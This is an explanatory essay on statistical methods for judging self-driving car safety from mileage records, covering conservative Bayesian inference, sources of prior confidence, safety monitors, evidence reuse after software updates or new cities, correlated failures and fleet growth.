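A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a death about every 92 million miles, while each of the first few deaths adds at least 130 million miles to the target. On average, the target therefore grows faster than the fleet's mileage. A much safer fleet will eventually reach the target. If an assessor checks every quarter and stops at the first success, the fleet has several chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence would be somewhat below 95%.

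One death in 271 million miles is weak evidence either way. A fleet with the national average death rate would have about a 20% chance of one death or none over that distance. In 2025, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* noted that Waymo's first seven million miles were too few for claims about fatal accidents. Waymo has now driven nearly 40 times as far, which is still too few miles for such claims.

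The national average is also an imperfect benchmark for a single fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has had one crash in 100. The national death rate is calculated the first way, dividing deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fair benchmark for the fleet would therefore be a higher death rate, at least on the same kinds of roads, and the distance needed would be shorter.

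Waymo has also used simulation to try to estimate the effect on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that people make. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

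The fall in serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, because speeding and drunk driving contribute to both. The strength of this inference depends on whether the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for human and computer drivers. Waymo has had too few serious or fatal crashes (three in total) to test that.

### New models and other companies

A mishap rate applies to a particular system in particular conditions, so even Waymo has little relevant evidence when it enters a new city. Its cars drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injuries or deaths, which the data page shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The same result in Los Angeles is strong evidence, because human drivers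 would have had about ten such crashes there.

Waymo does not treat the total as approval for what it does next. In July 2026 it was testing its software in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board, before letting it drive without one. The company says its crash comparison does not establish whether a system is safe enough. It decides that before each new software release, using its safety framework and a safety case, and afterwards uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. Strigini drew the same distinction in his answer to Jones.

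The record is even weaker evidence about a different company's cars. Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, under the same state rules. The IIHS researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to call the police about, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. That doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often per mile, because nobody outside the company had the mileage data to calculate the rate. But a regulator could not have learned about the faults that ended Cruise's programme from Waymo's good record in the same city.

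Most companies still don't publish their driverless miles, and federal rules don't require them to. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports crashes. It can show, for example, that a larger share of one group's crashes happens at intersections, but not whether the group crashes often or rarely. California's new rules do require companies to report miles travelled, but IIHS president David Harkey considers the present national system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

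Looking back at successful fleets can also make the whole technology seem safer than it is. A company may stop driving after a bad early crash, while one that avoids such a crash goes on to drive hundreds of millions of miles. Most of the available mileage therefore comes from the fleets that did well. A regulator who judged a newcomer by the industry's combined record would give too little weight to the companies that failed.

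A long record can still support the next decision indirectly. If Waymo predicts before each expansion that its cars will be safe, and the results keep confirming the prediction, an assessor has grounds to trust the company's process for the next city. The assessor can then have more prior confidence in a new model than its own first few thousand miles would justify. The size of that increase depends on how closely the new model resembles the cars that produced the record, and on whether its developer uses the same process. A company without such a history needs other evidence to justify prior confidence.

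## Where the confidence before operation comes from

A regulator has to accept the prior confidence in a CBI calculation before accepting the result. In Bishop and colleagues' method, an assessor who wants 95% confidence needs prior confidence of about 82% for a period as long as the existing record, and about 95% for a period 100 times as long. The assessor therefore needs evidence for a figure such as 80% or 90%, and that evidence is hardest to find for a car that drives by machine learning.

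### What 90% prior confidence is worth

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how much test driving a strong prior belief could save. They applied CBI to the claim that a car's death rate is no higher than the human average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car meets an engineering goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that. After 69 million miles without a death, this assessor can be 95% confident in the claim. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles.

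In the worst case, the assessor's remaining 10% of belief falls on a car only just worse than the human average, since that is the unacceptable car most likely to produce a clean record. The other 90% falls on a car that exactly meets the goal. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the required bound. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the bound are

[θ / (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n).

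Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, needs a record that roughly doubles those odds, which takes 69 million miles. The 2019 study gives the distances for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the distances for other values.

| Prior confidence in the engineering goal | Starting odds | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
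| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 144 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | none |

The prior reduces the number of miles needed only if it is above about 50%. The comparison with Kalra and Paddock is loose because their 95% describes how strict the test is, not a degree of belief.

Being 90% sure that a car meets the engineering goal of about one death in nine billion miles is a strong belief. The 2019 study suggests that this confidence could come from relatively simple safety channels that back up the learned driving functions and don't use machine learning themselves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how an assessor might arrive at a figure. The assessor would start from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of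 safety faults after long use, then lower it for doubts about those data and raise it for failure-free simulation. The paper gives no such figure for a real car and concludes that researchers still need to investigate how to support beliefs this strong.

### Development standards and formal proofs

Good development practice can support a belief that software has no dangerous fault, but not a belief that it has a particular failure rate. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) consider more than 90% confidence that software is fault-free plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is extremely simple, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and engineers have checked it with great effort. In the second, the claim covers only certain failures, such as deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever),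 and a formal proof or similarly rigorous checks rule them out. Otherwise, they consider even moderate confidence very hard to justify, because hardly anyone collects statistics on how often verified programs turn out to be faulty.

*Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (Bloomfield and Guerra, 2002) describes a model of the development process in which each phase creates or detects faults. The model can be used to estimate how many faults remain at release. Suppose developers introduce 100 dangerous faults, and each of three successive checks finds 90% of the faults that reach it. On average 0.1 faults remain, and if each fault escapes independently, there is about a 90% chance that none remain. If each check finds only 80%, that chance falls to about 45%. An assessor would need good data on the checks to tell these two cases apart.

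Development standards and proofs justify much less confidence in machine-learned functions than in conventional software. A reviewer can trace each piece of conventional code back to the written requirements behind its design, but training produces a network without deriving it from requirements in this way. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of networks, but they can't prove that a network will always detect a pedestrian, because nobody has formally defined which images contain one. An assessor can therefore use development standards to support a numerical level of confidence in the conventional parts of the car, such as the program that applies the brakes, but has almost no basis for doing so for the learned perception system.

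### How reliable are experts' judgements?

Experts have sometimes been badly wrong about systems that were expensive to develop and verify. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Two notorious failures show how bad a faulty system can be even after careful verification, though not how often experts are wrong, since nobody has counted the comparable systems that worked. An assessor who is 90% sure of a design therefore can't assume that the remaining 10% chance covers only systems that rarely fail, and CBI doesn't assume this.

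A small amount of testing can rule out the worst of these cases. Bertolino and Strigini note that a single realistic test would expose a defect like Ariane's. About 200 realistic starts would have had a 95% chance of revealing the Shuttle's defect. For a self-driving car, a modest amount of supervised driving could similarly support the belief that the car is at least not terrible. Bishop and colleagues' plan depends on that belief for its first month.

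*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to check experts' confidence directly. The aviation guidelines DO-178C set 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for software at a much less critical level. In the paper's theory, meeting more of these objectives gives certifiers more confidence that the software is fault-free. The experiment would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met one group of objectives, such as the seven concerning low-level requirements, and estimate how many would ever fail because of a flaw in those requirements. The researchers would also look at how many real systems of this kind had been in use without such a failure.

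If certifiers expected one faulty system in 100 and the field record showed ten, an assessor would know to discount their confidence. A favourable record would have to cover a fair number of systems, because a method that leaves a fault in 10% of its products still has about a 5% chance of producing 29 good ones in a row. Each system would also need to have been in service for a long time, or a rare fault might not have appeared. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses, and they published the idea as a proposal, without results.

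Even good results for DO-178C would provide little evidence about learned functions, which don't have low-level requirements of this kind. A car developer could still benefit from the procedure by recording its assessors' confidence before each software release and later counting how many releases had a dangerous fault. Frequent releases would supply data much faster than new airliners do, although faults that rarely cause a crash would remain hard to count.

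### Simulation, track tests and supervised driving

Simulation can test the complete learned driver and cover distances that no test fleet could. According to the 2020 study by Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles. If one unchanged version of a car drove that far in a perfectly realistic simulator without killing anyone, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 deaths per 10 billion miles, about 1/36 of the average rate for human drivers.

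The simulator may not be perfectly realistic. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that it reproduces the situations in which the car could kill someone, at roughly the right frequency. If it doesn't, flawless simulated driving guarantees nothing about the real car. The assessor can therefore guarantee only about 80% prior confidence, however many simulated miles the car completes. Bishop and colleagues give doubt about the realism of simulation as one reason for choosing 80% in their example of a growing test fleet. A developer can compare the simulator's predictions with common events on the road, such as hard braking, but the comparison is much weaker for events too rare to have occurred in road tests.

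On a closed track, engineers can test the real car under real physics and stage a hazard as often as they like. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 miles of normal driving. Meeting it 300 times on the road would take about 30 million miles. If the car handles it 300 times in a row on the track, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure is 1% per encounter, provided the staged versions vary as much as the real ones. This bound applies only to that hazard. Track tests can't cover hazards that the engineers didn't think of, and those may be the ones that a learned function handles worst.

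Supervised driving on public roads also produces records of disengagements, when the safety driver takes over from the car. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and found them useful for planning tests. The 2020 study rejects the trend in disengagements as a measure of safety, because safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck. An assessor could derive a prior from such data only after removing the irrelevant events and adding the missed ones. The model's high-confidence predictions would also need to have been reliable, which researchers have rarely checked. Predictions made with 99% confidence, for example, should have been right about 99% of the time.

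### Simple monitors in mines and in traffic

Since nobody can verify the learned driver completely, most developers add a safety monitor that can brake or stop the vehicle. If the monitor prevents every accident that the learned driver would otherwise cause, the assessor needs confidence only in the monitor. A monitor can be much simpler than the driver. One example from Bishop and colleagues uses lidar, a laser distance sensor, to detect a fixed obstacle and brakes if the vehicle approaches it too fast.

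In a mine or factory, such a monitor could plausibly be fault-free. Vehicles there follow a few known routes at limited speeds, and the operator can keep people out. A truck that stops for every obstacle loses some time but seldom creates a new danger. Engineers can therefore list the hazards and check the monitor's response to each. Bishop and colleagues think this could support a high probability that the monitor is fault-free, but never certainty, because the engineers may have misunderstood a hazard or made a mistake in verification.

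City traffic makes the monitor more complicated and stopping less safe. A cyclist beside the car may be about to turn, and a child may be hidden behind a parked van, so the monitor would have to predict what people will do. Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. A car that stopped whenever safety was in doubt would also be useless as a taxi, so developers have to trade safety against journey times. Bishop and colleagues don't claim that the monitor can be fault-free, although they allow that a manufacturer might try to build one that engineers could verify for all hazardous situations.

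Some researchers propose monitors that are themselves learned. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that receives the same inputs as the learned component and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor could catch mistakes that no simple rule would. But an assessor can't cite simplicity as a reason for confidence in it, and poor visibility could mislead both the monitor and the component it checks.

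An imperfect monitor's success rate depends on the vehicle it guards. Suppose a learned driver creates 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres. Of these, 99 involve an obstacle straight ahead, which the monitor always handles, and one involves something it can't handle. The monitor is 99% effective, and the car has one accident. Retraining then removes 50 of the obstacle cases but introduces one more situation that the monitor can't handle. The learned driver now creates only 51 dangerous situations, but the car has two accidents, and the monitor's effectiveness has fallen to 96% even though the monitor hasn't changed.

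Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect when they simulated the testing of a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the controller itself safer but the whole vehicle less safe. The simulation doesn't show how common the effect is in real cars, but it is enough to show that a monitor's measured effectiveness in one vehicle can't be assumed to hold in another.

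A fault-free monitor would avoid this problem, because it would handle every dangerous situation whatever the mix. The argument from monitors is therefore strongest in a mine, where a monitor could plausibly be fault-free. In a city, an assessor has to test the monitor together with the learned driver, and the monitor is no longer an independent source of prior confidence.

### Hazard models

An assessor may have figures for parts of a car but still need one for the whole. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, built a mathematical model that connects the two. The car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. When a hazard arises, the perception system may overlook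 it for a while. The driving policy, which decides how the car responds, may also fail even when perception works. In this model the driving policy includes any safety monitor.

Recordings of human drivers supplied the rates at which cars move between these states. Other datasets can show how often a perception system overlooks an object and for how long. Popov and colleagues had no suitable data on how often a hazard leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values to see how much the result changed.

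The risk calculation covered 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving. When perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and the driving policy responded perfectly to every hazard detected in time, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1%. With perfect perception, increasing the driving policy's assumed failure rate from 10^(−6) to 10^(−5) raised the chance of any accident from well below 1% to over 3%. When both could fail, most of the risk came from the driving policy's response to correctly detected hazards. A developer with limited time would therefore gain most from better evidence about that response, and could use rough estimates for some of the other quantities.

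An assessor can use the model to turn confidence about components into confidence about accidents. For example, an assessor who accepts the model and is 80% sure that all the important failure rates are below certain values can be 80% sure that the accident rate is below the corresponding value. But the model doesn't justify the 80%, and Popov and colleagues consider their assumed perception failure rates likely to be very optimistic. They also think that demonstrating a failure rate of 10^(−6) for the driving policy may be very hard. Their example includes only hazards that require braking and only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, so it leaves out pedestrians. They suggest using such a model for an initial claim, which an assessor would then combine with other evidence.

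### A number for a machine-learned driver

Prior confidence of 90% is defensible for a truck that operates in a closed mine and has a simple, thoroughly checked monitor, but no comparable argument exists for a city car. Of these sources, only simulation tests the whole learned driver over enough miles to support a claim of a very low death rate. The resulting confidence can't exceed the assessor's confidence in the simulator, which nobody has measured precisely enough to distinguish 80% from 50%.

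How much this matters depends on the length of the next period. The CBI formula gives these guarantees after a record without mishaps:

| Prior confidence | Next period is a tenth of the record | Equal to the record | Three times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 62% | 42% |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 70% |
| 80% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 95% |

If an assessor claims 80% prior confidence but the evidence supports only 50%, the guaranteed chance of avoiding a mishap over a period three times as long as the record drops from 90% to 70%. For a period a tenth as long as the record, it drops only from 99% to 97%. An authority that doubts the assessor's figure can therefore limit the effect of an overstatement by approving short extensions. But judged before the programme starts, the guaranteed chance of completing all of it without a mishap is still only about 50% if prior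 confidence is 50%, even with short extensions.

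## Whether past operation still counts after a change

The CBI calculation assumes that the next period of operation will resemble past operation. This holds only if the car's software and driving conditions stay the same and its mishaps don't cluster.

### Three assumptions about driving

Suppose a fleet has driven a million kilometres without a mishap, and its developer then retrains the network that detects pedestrians. The fleet built that record with the old network. The new one may detect more people at night but miss wheelchair users whom the old one detected. In mines and factories, Bishop and colleagues expect vehicles to stay the same, because engineers traditionally avoid changing a safety-critical function after paying to verify it. For mass-market cars, they accept that the basic model holds only for the short periods between upgrades.

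The driving conditions can change even if the car doesn't. A car might average one mishap per 10 million kilometres on dry roads and one per 100,000 kilometres on ice. It would have a 90% chance of completing a one-million-kilometre summer trial without a mishap. If 10% of its winter driving were on ice, its average mishap rate in winter would be 11 times its summer rate, and its chance of covering the same distance without a mishap would fall to 34%. A longer summer trial would not reveal the problem, because the car would still never drive on ice.

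The outcomes of successive miles are not independent when one cause affects many of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads a car to make a series of mistakes. Successes can also cluster. A car that manages one lap of a quiet block will probably manage the rest, so a thousand laps provide much less evidence than a thousand different journeys.

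### Does every update erase the record?

Les Chambers, a systems engineer, argued on the safety mailing list in December 2025 that a change to a line of code or to a single parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. He added that he has never known a complex system to stay the same. His example is the Cloudflare outage of 2 July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule at the internet infrastructure company took down a large part of the internet.

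The example shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so a developer can't keep the old record merely because an update is small. But if most of a car's behaviour is the same after one parameter is altered, discarding the whole record wastes evidence.

In a message that Chambers quotes, Strigini concedes that assumptions of invariance are "normally wrong". He still finds them useful as a best case for exposing claims that rest on too short a record, but this use doesn't help a developer who wants to rely on a long record.

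Bishop and colleagues argue that if a developer can show convincingly that a change did not make the car less safe, an assessor can count the old version's operation as if it belonged to the new one. Any error would understate the new version's safety. The same reasoning applies to a move to easier roads.

An attempted repair does not establish this by itself. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may only make the pfd go up and down, without a clear downward trend. Keeping the record after a repair can be stricter than starting again, because the record includes the failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in favour of keeping both the failure and the earlier successes, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. Suppose a program must show a pfd below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence and fails on its 500th test. After the repair,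 it needs about 4,600 further failure-free tests if the tester starts again, and about 6,100 if the tester keeps the record. If the failure comes late enough, keeping the record requires fewer further tests than starting again.

### From city A to city B

Nobody can be certain that a change is harmless, so the assessor needs to include that doubt in the calculation. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues showed how to do this for a car that has driven in city A and is about to move to city B. The same calculation covers a change from software version A to version B.

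The assessor starts with the beliefs used earlier for a single system, including 90% confidence that the car's death rate in city A is 100 times lower than the human average. The assessor also believes, with probability φ, that the death rate in city B is no higher than in A, and wants to reach 95% confidence that the rate in B is at most the human average. The car has already driven 69 million miles in A without a death, which is just enough to support the same claim for A.

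For φ = 99%, the most pessimistic prior consists of three possibilities:

- With probability 89%, the car meets the strict goal in both cities.
- With probability 10%, it is slightly worse than the human average in both.
- With probability 1%, it is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than the human average in B.

The miles in A are evidence against the car being unacceptable in both cities, but they do not help rule out that it is almost perfect in A and unacceptable in B, because such a car would nearly always have a clean record in A. Only driving in B can rule that out. Zhao and colleagues give the distances for φ of 100%, 99% and 80% (rounding the last to 170 million miles), and the other two distances follow from their formula.

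| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles still needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

When φ is 95% or below, the car needs more miles in B than it needed in A, even though the assessor has extra evidence. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor had 90% confidence in the strict goal for A but has no direct belief about B, only a comparison with A. They advise assessors to keep the old evidence and compare the results with and without it.

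More driving in A reduces the driving needed in B only up to a point. If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A, about 93 million death-free miles in A would make further driving in B unnecessary. At 80% confidence, the car needs at least about 160 million miles in B, however far it has driven in A. After billions of death-free miles in A, the requirement for B even starts to rise. Such a record suggests that the car is almost perfect in A, so it would have to be almost perfect in B too to be no worse there, and the assessor's original doubt about this matters more.

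A small doubt about an update weakens a period claim less than a rate claim. Suppose an assessor is initially 80% confident that the old version is fault-free, and the next period is three times as long as the record. For an unchanged car, CBI guarantees an 89.8% probability of no mishap. For a new version that has not yet driven, the worst case is that the old version was fault-free and the new one fails almost immediately. The guaranteed probability is then 88.7% if the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, 84.3% at 95%, and 68% at 80%. One percentage point of doubt about the update therefore lowers the guarantee by about one percentage point, whereas the rate claim in city B would need another 19 million miles.

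### A framework for a change of season

Several industries already accept a new system if it is no worse than an existing one. European rail has such a rule, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves some devices as substantially equivalent to older ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that these rules don't specify how much weight to give a judgement of "no worse" once new evidence arrives. In practice, assessors often reuse all of the old evidence or none of it.

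Their framework, from August 2026, gives the old evidence partial credit. It adds a direct prior belief about the new conditions, which the two-city calculation lacked. The assessor supplies these inputs:

- a low failure probability ε, and the confidence θ that the car achieves it, taken separately for the old and the new conditions;
- the confidence φ that the new conditions are no worse than the old;
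- the number of failure-free driving situations in each set of conditions;
- the required bound on the failure probability in the new conditions.

In the example, a car has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will continue in spring and summer with the same software. Adverse situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving. On these grounds, the example sets φ at 90%. It also sets ε at 1 in 10,000, θ at 80% and the required bound at 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free situations in summer, the reported confidence in the bound is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. The 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a summer situation. Extending the winter record adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about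 whether summer is no worse than winter.

The example's inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet. No formula derives the 90% confidence from the 14% and 9%. Fewer rainy days would not make summer safer for a car that handles rain well but has trouble with the cyclists who come out in good weather. The paper also omits its proof, and the lower figure of 84.4% looks slightly too high, because the formula for a single system gives 82.7% when there is no winter record. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation before using the numbers.

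The example also covers the easier direction, from winter to summer. A developer with a clean summer trial would have to argue that winter is no worse, and few assessors would believe that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the 2020 calculation is the closer guide for those.

### Failures that come in clusters

An assessor who does everything described so far can still overestimate the evidence, because each failure-free mile counts in full only if the miles are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens when the assessor is slightly unsure of that independence.

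They use a model with two unknown quantities, the pfd x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). The probability that a failure follows a success is

h = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x),

and the probability of passing n tests is

(1 − x)(1 − h)^(n−1).

When λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average. Bursts are ten times rarer than single failures would be at the same pfd, so 1,000 clean tests provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. When λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

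The main example is a nuclear protection system with a required probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. The assessors are between 60% and 83% confident beforehand that it meets this bound. They allow a 5% probability each for positive and negative correlation between test outcomes. As the system passes more tests, the conservative confidence at first rises almost as it would if the outcomes were independent, but then peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. The doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect.

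A simpler prior in Salako and Zhao's second study shows the size of the fall. The assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. The right-hand column below comes from their model with a 5% doubt that the outcomes are positively correlated.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
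| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A system with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, so such a long clean record is easier to explain by a problem with the tests. They may all have been easy in the same way, or the oracle may have missed the failures. Belief that the system is fault-free keeps confidence from collapsing, because a fault-free system would also pass every test. If the assessor is 70% sure of this beforehand, confidence levels off at about 93% with the same 5% doubt about the tests.

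Nobody expects a city car to be fault-free, so Salako and Zhao give the assessor of a self-driving car a goal of one death per 10 billion miles and a required bound of one per 100 million. Confidence again falls eventually, even if no deaths occur. In the single-system example, 69 million death-free miles justified 95% confidence. With a 5% doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence peaks slightly above 94%, so no death-free distance would justify 95%.

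These results concern bounds on the pfd. Salako and Zhao suggest that other measures might be more or less robust, and their model implies that a period claim is much more robust. In the model, the demand after a success fails with probability h, regardless of what came earlier. The probability of a failure-free record followed by a failure-free period therefore has almost the same form as under independence, with h in place of the pfd, and the CBI guarantee barely changes. A car whose failures come in rare, long bursts may have an unacceptable death rate and still be likely to finish a short trial without a failure.

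That robustness depends on the clustering being the same in the next period as in the record. As Salako and Zhao acknowledge, the model has no seasons or other patterns over time, so it can't represent a car that does well all summer and fails in the first snow. For a period claim, the main danger is a long run of easy conditions that ends after the trial.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

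Incomplete records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, from August 2026, considers a safety monitor that allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not which type of failure it was.

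The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's total failure probability is at most about 1 in 9 billion per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a required bound. If no failures occur, the missing detail makes no difference because there are none to classify.

A single failure makes the calculations give very different results. If it comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the types of error needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and believes that even a good monitor has a tiny minimum probability of each type of error, needs about 10 trillion. For 4,000 cars running without a break, each making ten decisions a second, the first requirement takes about three days and the second about eight years.

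Without a minimum for each kind of error, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and never recovers. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. The assessor's beliefs allow the possibility that good monitors never intervene needlessly. In that worst case, the failure proves that this monitor is not good, and later successes can't change that. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred misses this possibility, because a good monitor could have made the other kind of error.

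CBI therefore doesn't protect an assessor who leaves out relevant evidence. If the failure types are lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

### What a developer who updates often would have to show

A developer can avoid arguing about changes by starting a new record with every version. But with monthly updates, each version begins with no record of operation. An assessor with 80% prior confidence can then guarantee only 80% for that version's first month, as for the first test car.

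To count a car's past operation as evidence after updates, the developer has to justify a numerical level of confidence that each update leaves the whole car no less safe. Testing only the retrained part is not enough. Terrosi and colleagues found that a better controller can make the vehicle less safe. The developer must also compare the old and new versions under the conditions of the next period, including any that the old version never met.

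The figure has to be very high because doubts about successive updates add up. If each of 12 monthly updates has a 99% chance of being harmless, there could be a 12% chance that at least one made the car worse. In the earlier example of a period claim, that would reduce the guarantee for the twelfth update from 89.8% to about 77%, if all the evidence came from the original version. Limiting the loss to about one percentage point would require 99.9% confidence in each update.

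A history of harmless updates could support such figures. By the earlier formula for a development method's track record, 98 harmless updates out of 98 would justify 99% confidence in the next one. But the developer must know that all 98 were harmless. Establishing this for fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles per version, far more than a phased release of the kind Koopman criticises would cover. A large fleet could collect the evidence for ordinary crashes between updates.

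To make these comparisons possible, each log entry needs the software version, the driving conditions and the type of any failure. Some failures are hard to label, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. The developer must then reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation used.

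## What happens as the fleet grows and when an accident occurs

A developer who can justify keeping a car's record across updates can extend its operation repeatedly, each time with a new claim about the next period. Whether a series of such claims can eventually replace certification is also disputed. It can for a small fleet of simple machines if the prior confidence is justified, but not for a car sold to millions of people, because even an acceptable model will eventually have accidents.

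### How long the horizon lasts in calendar time

A confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as 600 vehicle-months, so a growing fleet uses it up faster than one of constant size. Let r be the horizon as a multiple of past operation, t the time since operation began, and h the time until the horizon runs out. For a constant fleet, h = rt.

If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the number in use grows in proportion to t, and their total operation grows in proportion to t². By the end of the horizon, total operation will be 1 + r times what it is now:

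(t + h)² = (1 + r)t², so h = (√(1 + r) − 1)t.

For r = 5, √6 − 1 is about 1.45, so one year without an accident supports the safety claim for almost another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues point out that this result holds for any number of vehicles made per month, as long as that number stays constant.

A fleet that doubles every year grows faster still. If it has been doing so for a long time, its total operation also doubles every year, and the horizon ends when

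2^h = 1 + r, so h = ln(1 + r)/ln 2.

For r = 5 this is ln(6)/ln(2), or about 2.6 years. The formula does not depend on the elapsed time t, so the horizon stays at 2.6 years however long the fleet has run without an accident.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Constant fleet, after four years | Fleet growing at a constant rate, after four years | Fleet that has long doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
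| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 12 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

If a fleet doubles every year, a regulator who reviews it annually therefore needs a horizon at least equal to past operation. By the CBI formula, prior confidence must then be 67% for a 90% requirement and 82% for a 95% requirement. If the fleet triples every year, the figures rise to 77% and 88%. Waymo's driverless mileage has grown even faster, from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026. At that pace, Waymo would reach the end of a horizon of five times past operation in about 19 months.

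A sudden expansion of the fleet immediately shortens the horizon. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a factory has produced vehicles at a constant rate for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory would cut the horizon to 5.8 years. A fourfold increase in production would cut it to 4.5 years, and the horizon would take three more years without a mishap to return to 7.2.

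### A fleet of industrial vehicles

Bishop and colleagues work through the whole life of a hypothetical fleet in a restricted environment, such as a factory or mine. The assessor is 92% sure beforehand that the vehicles have no dangerous design fault and requires a 95% probability of no mishap. These figures give a horizon of five times past operation. Five vehicles run for 24 months as a pilot. A factory then adds ten vehicles a month.

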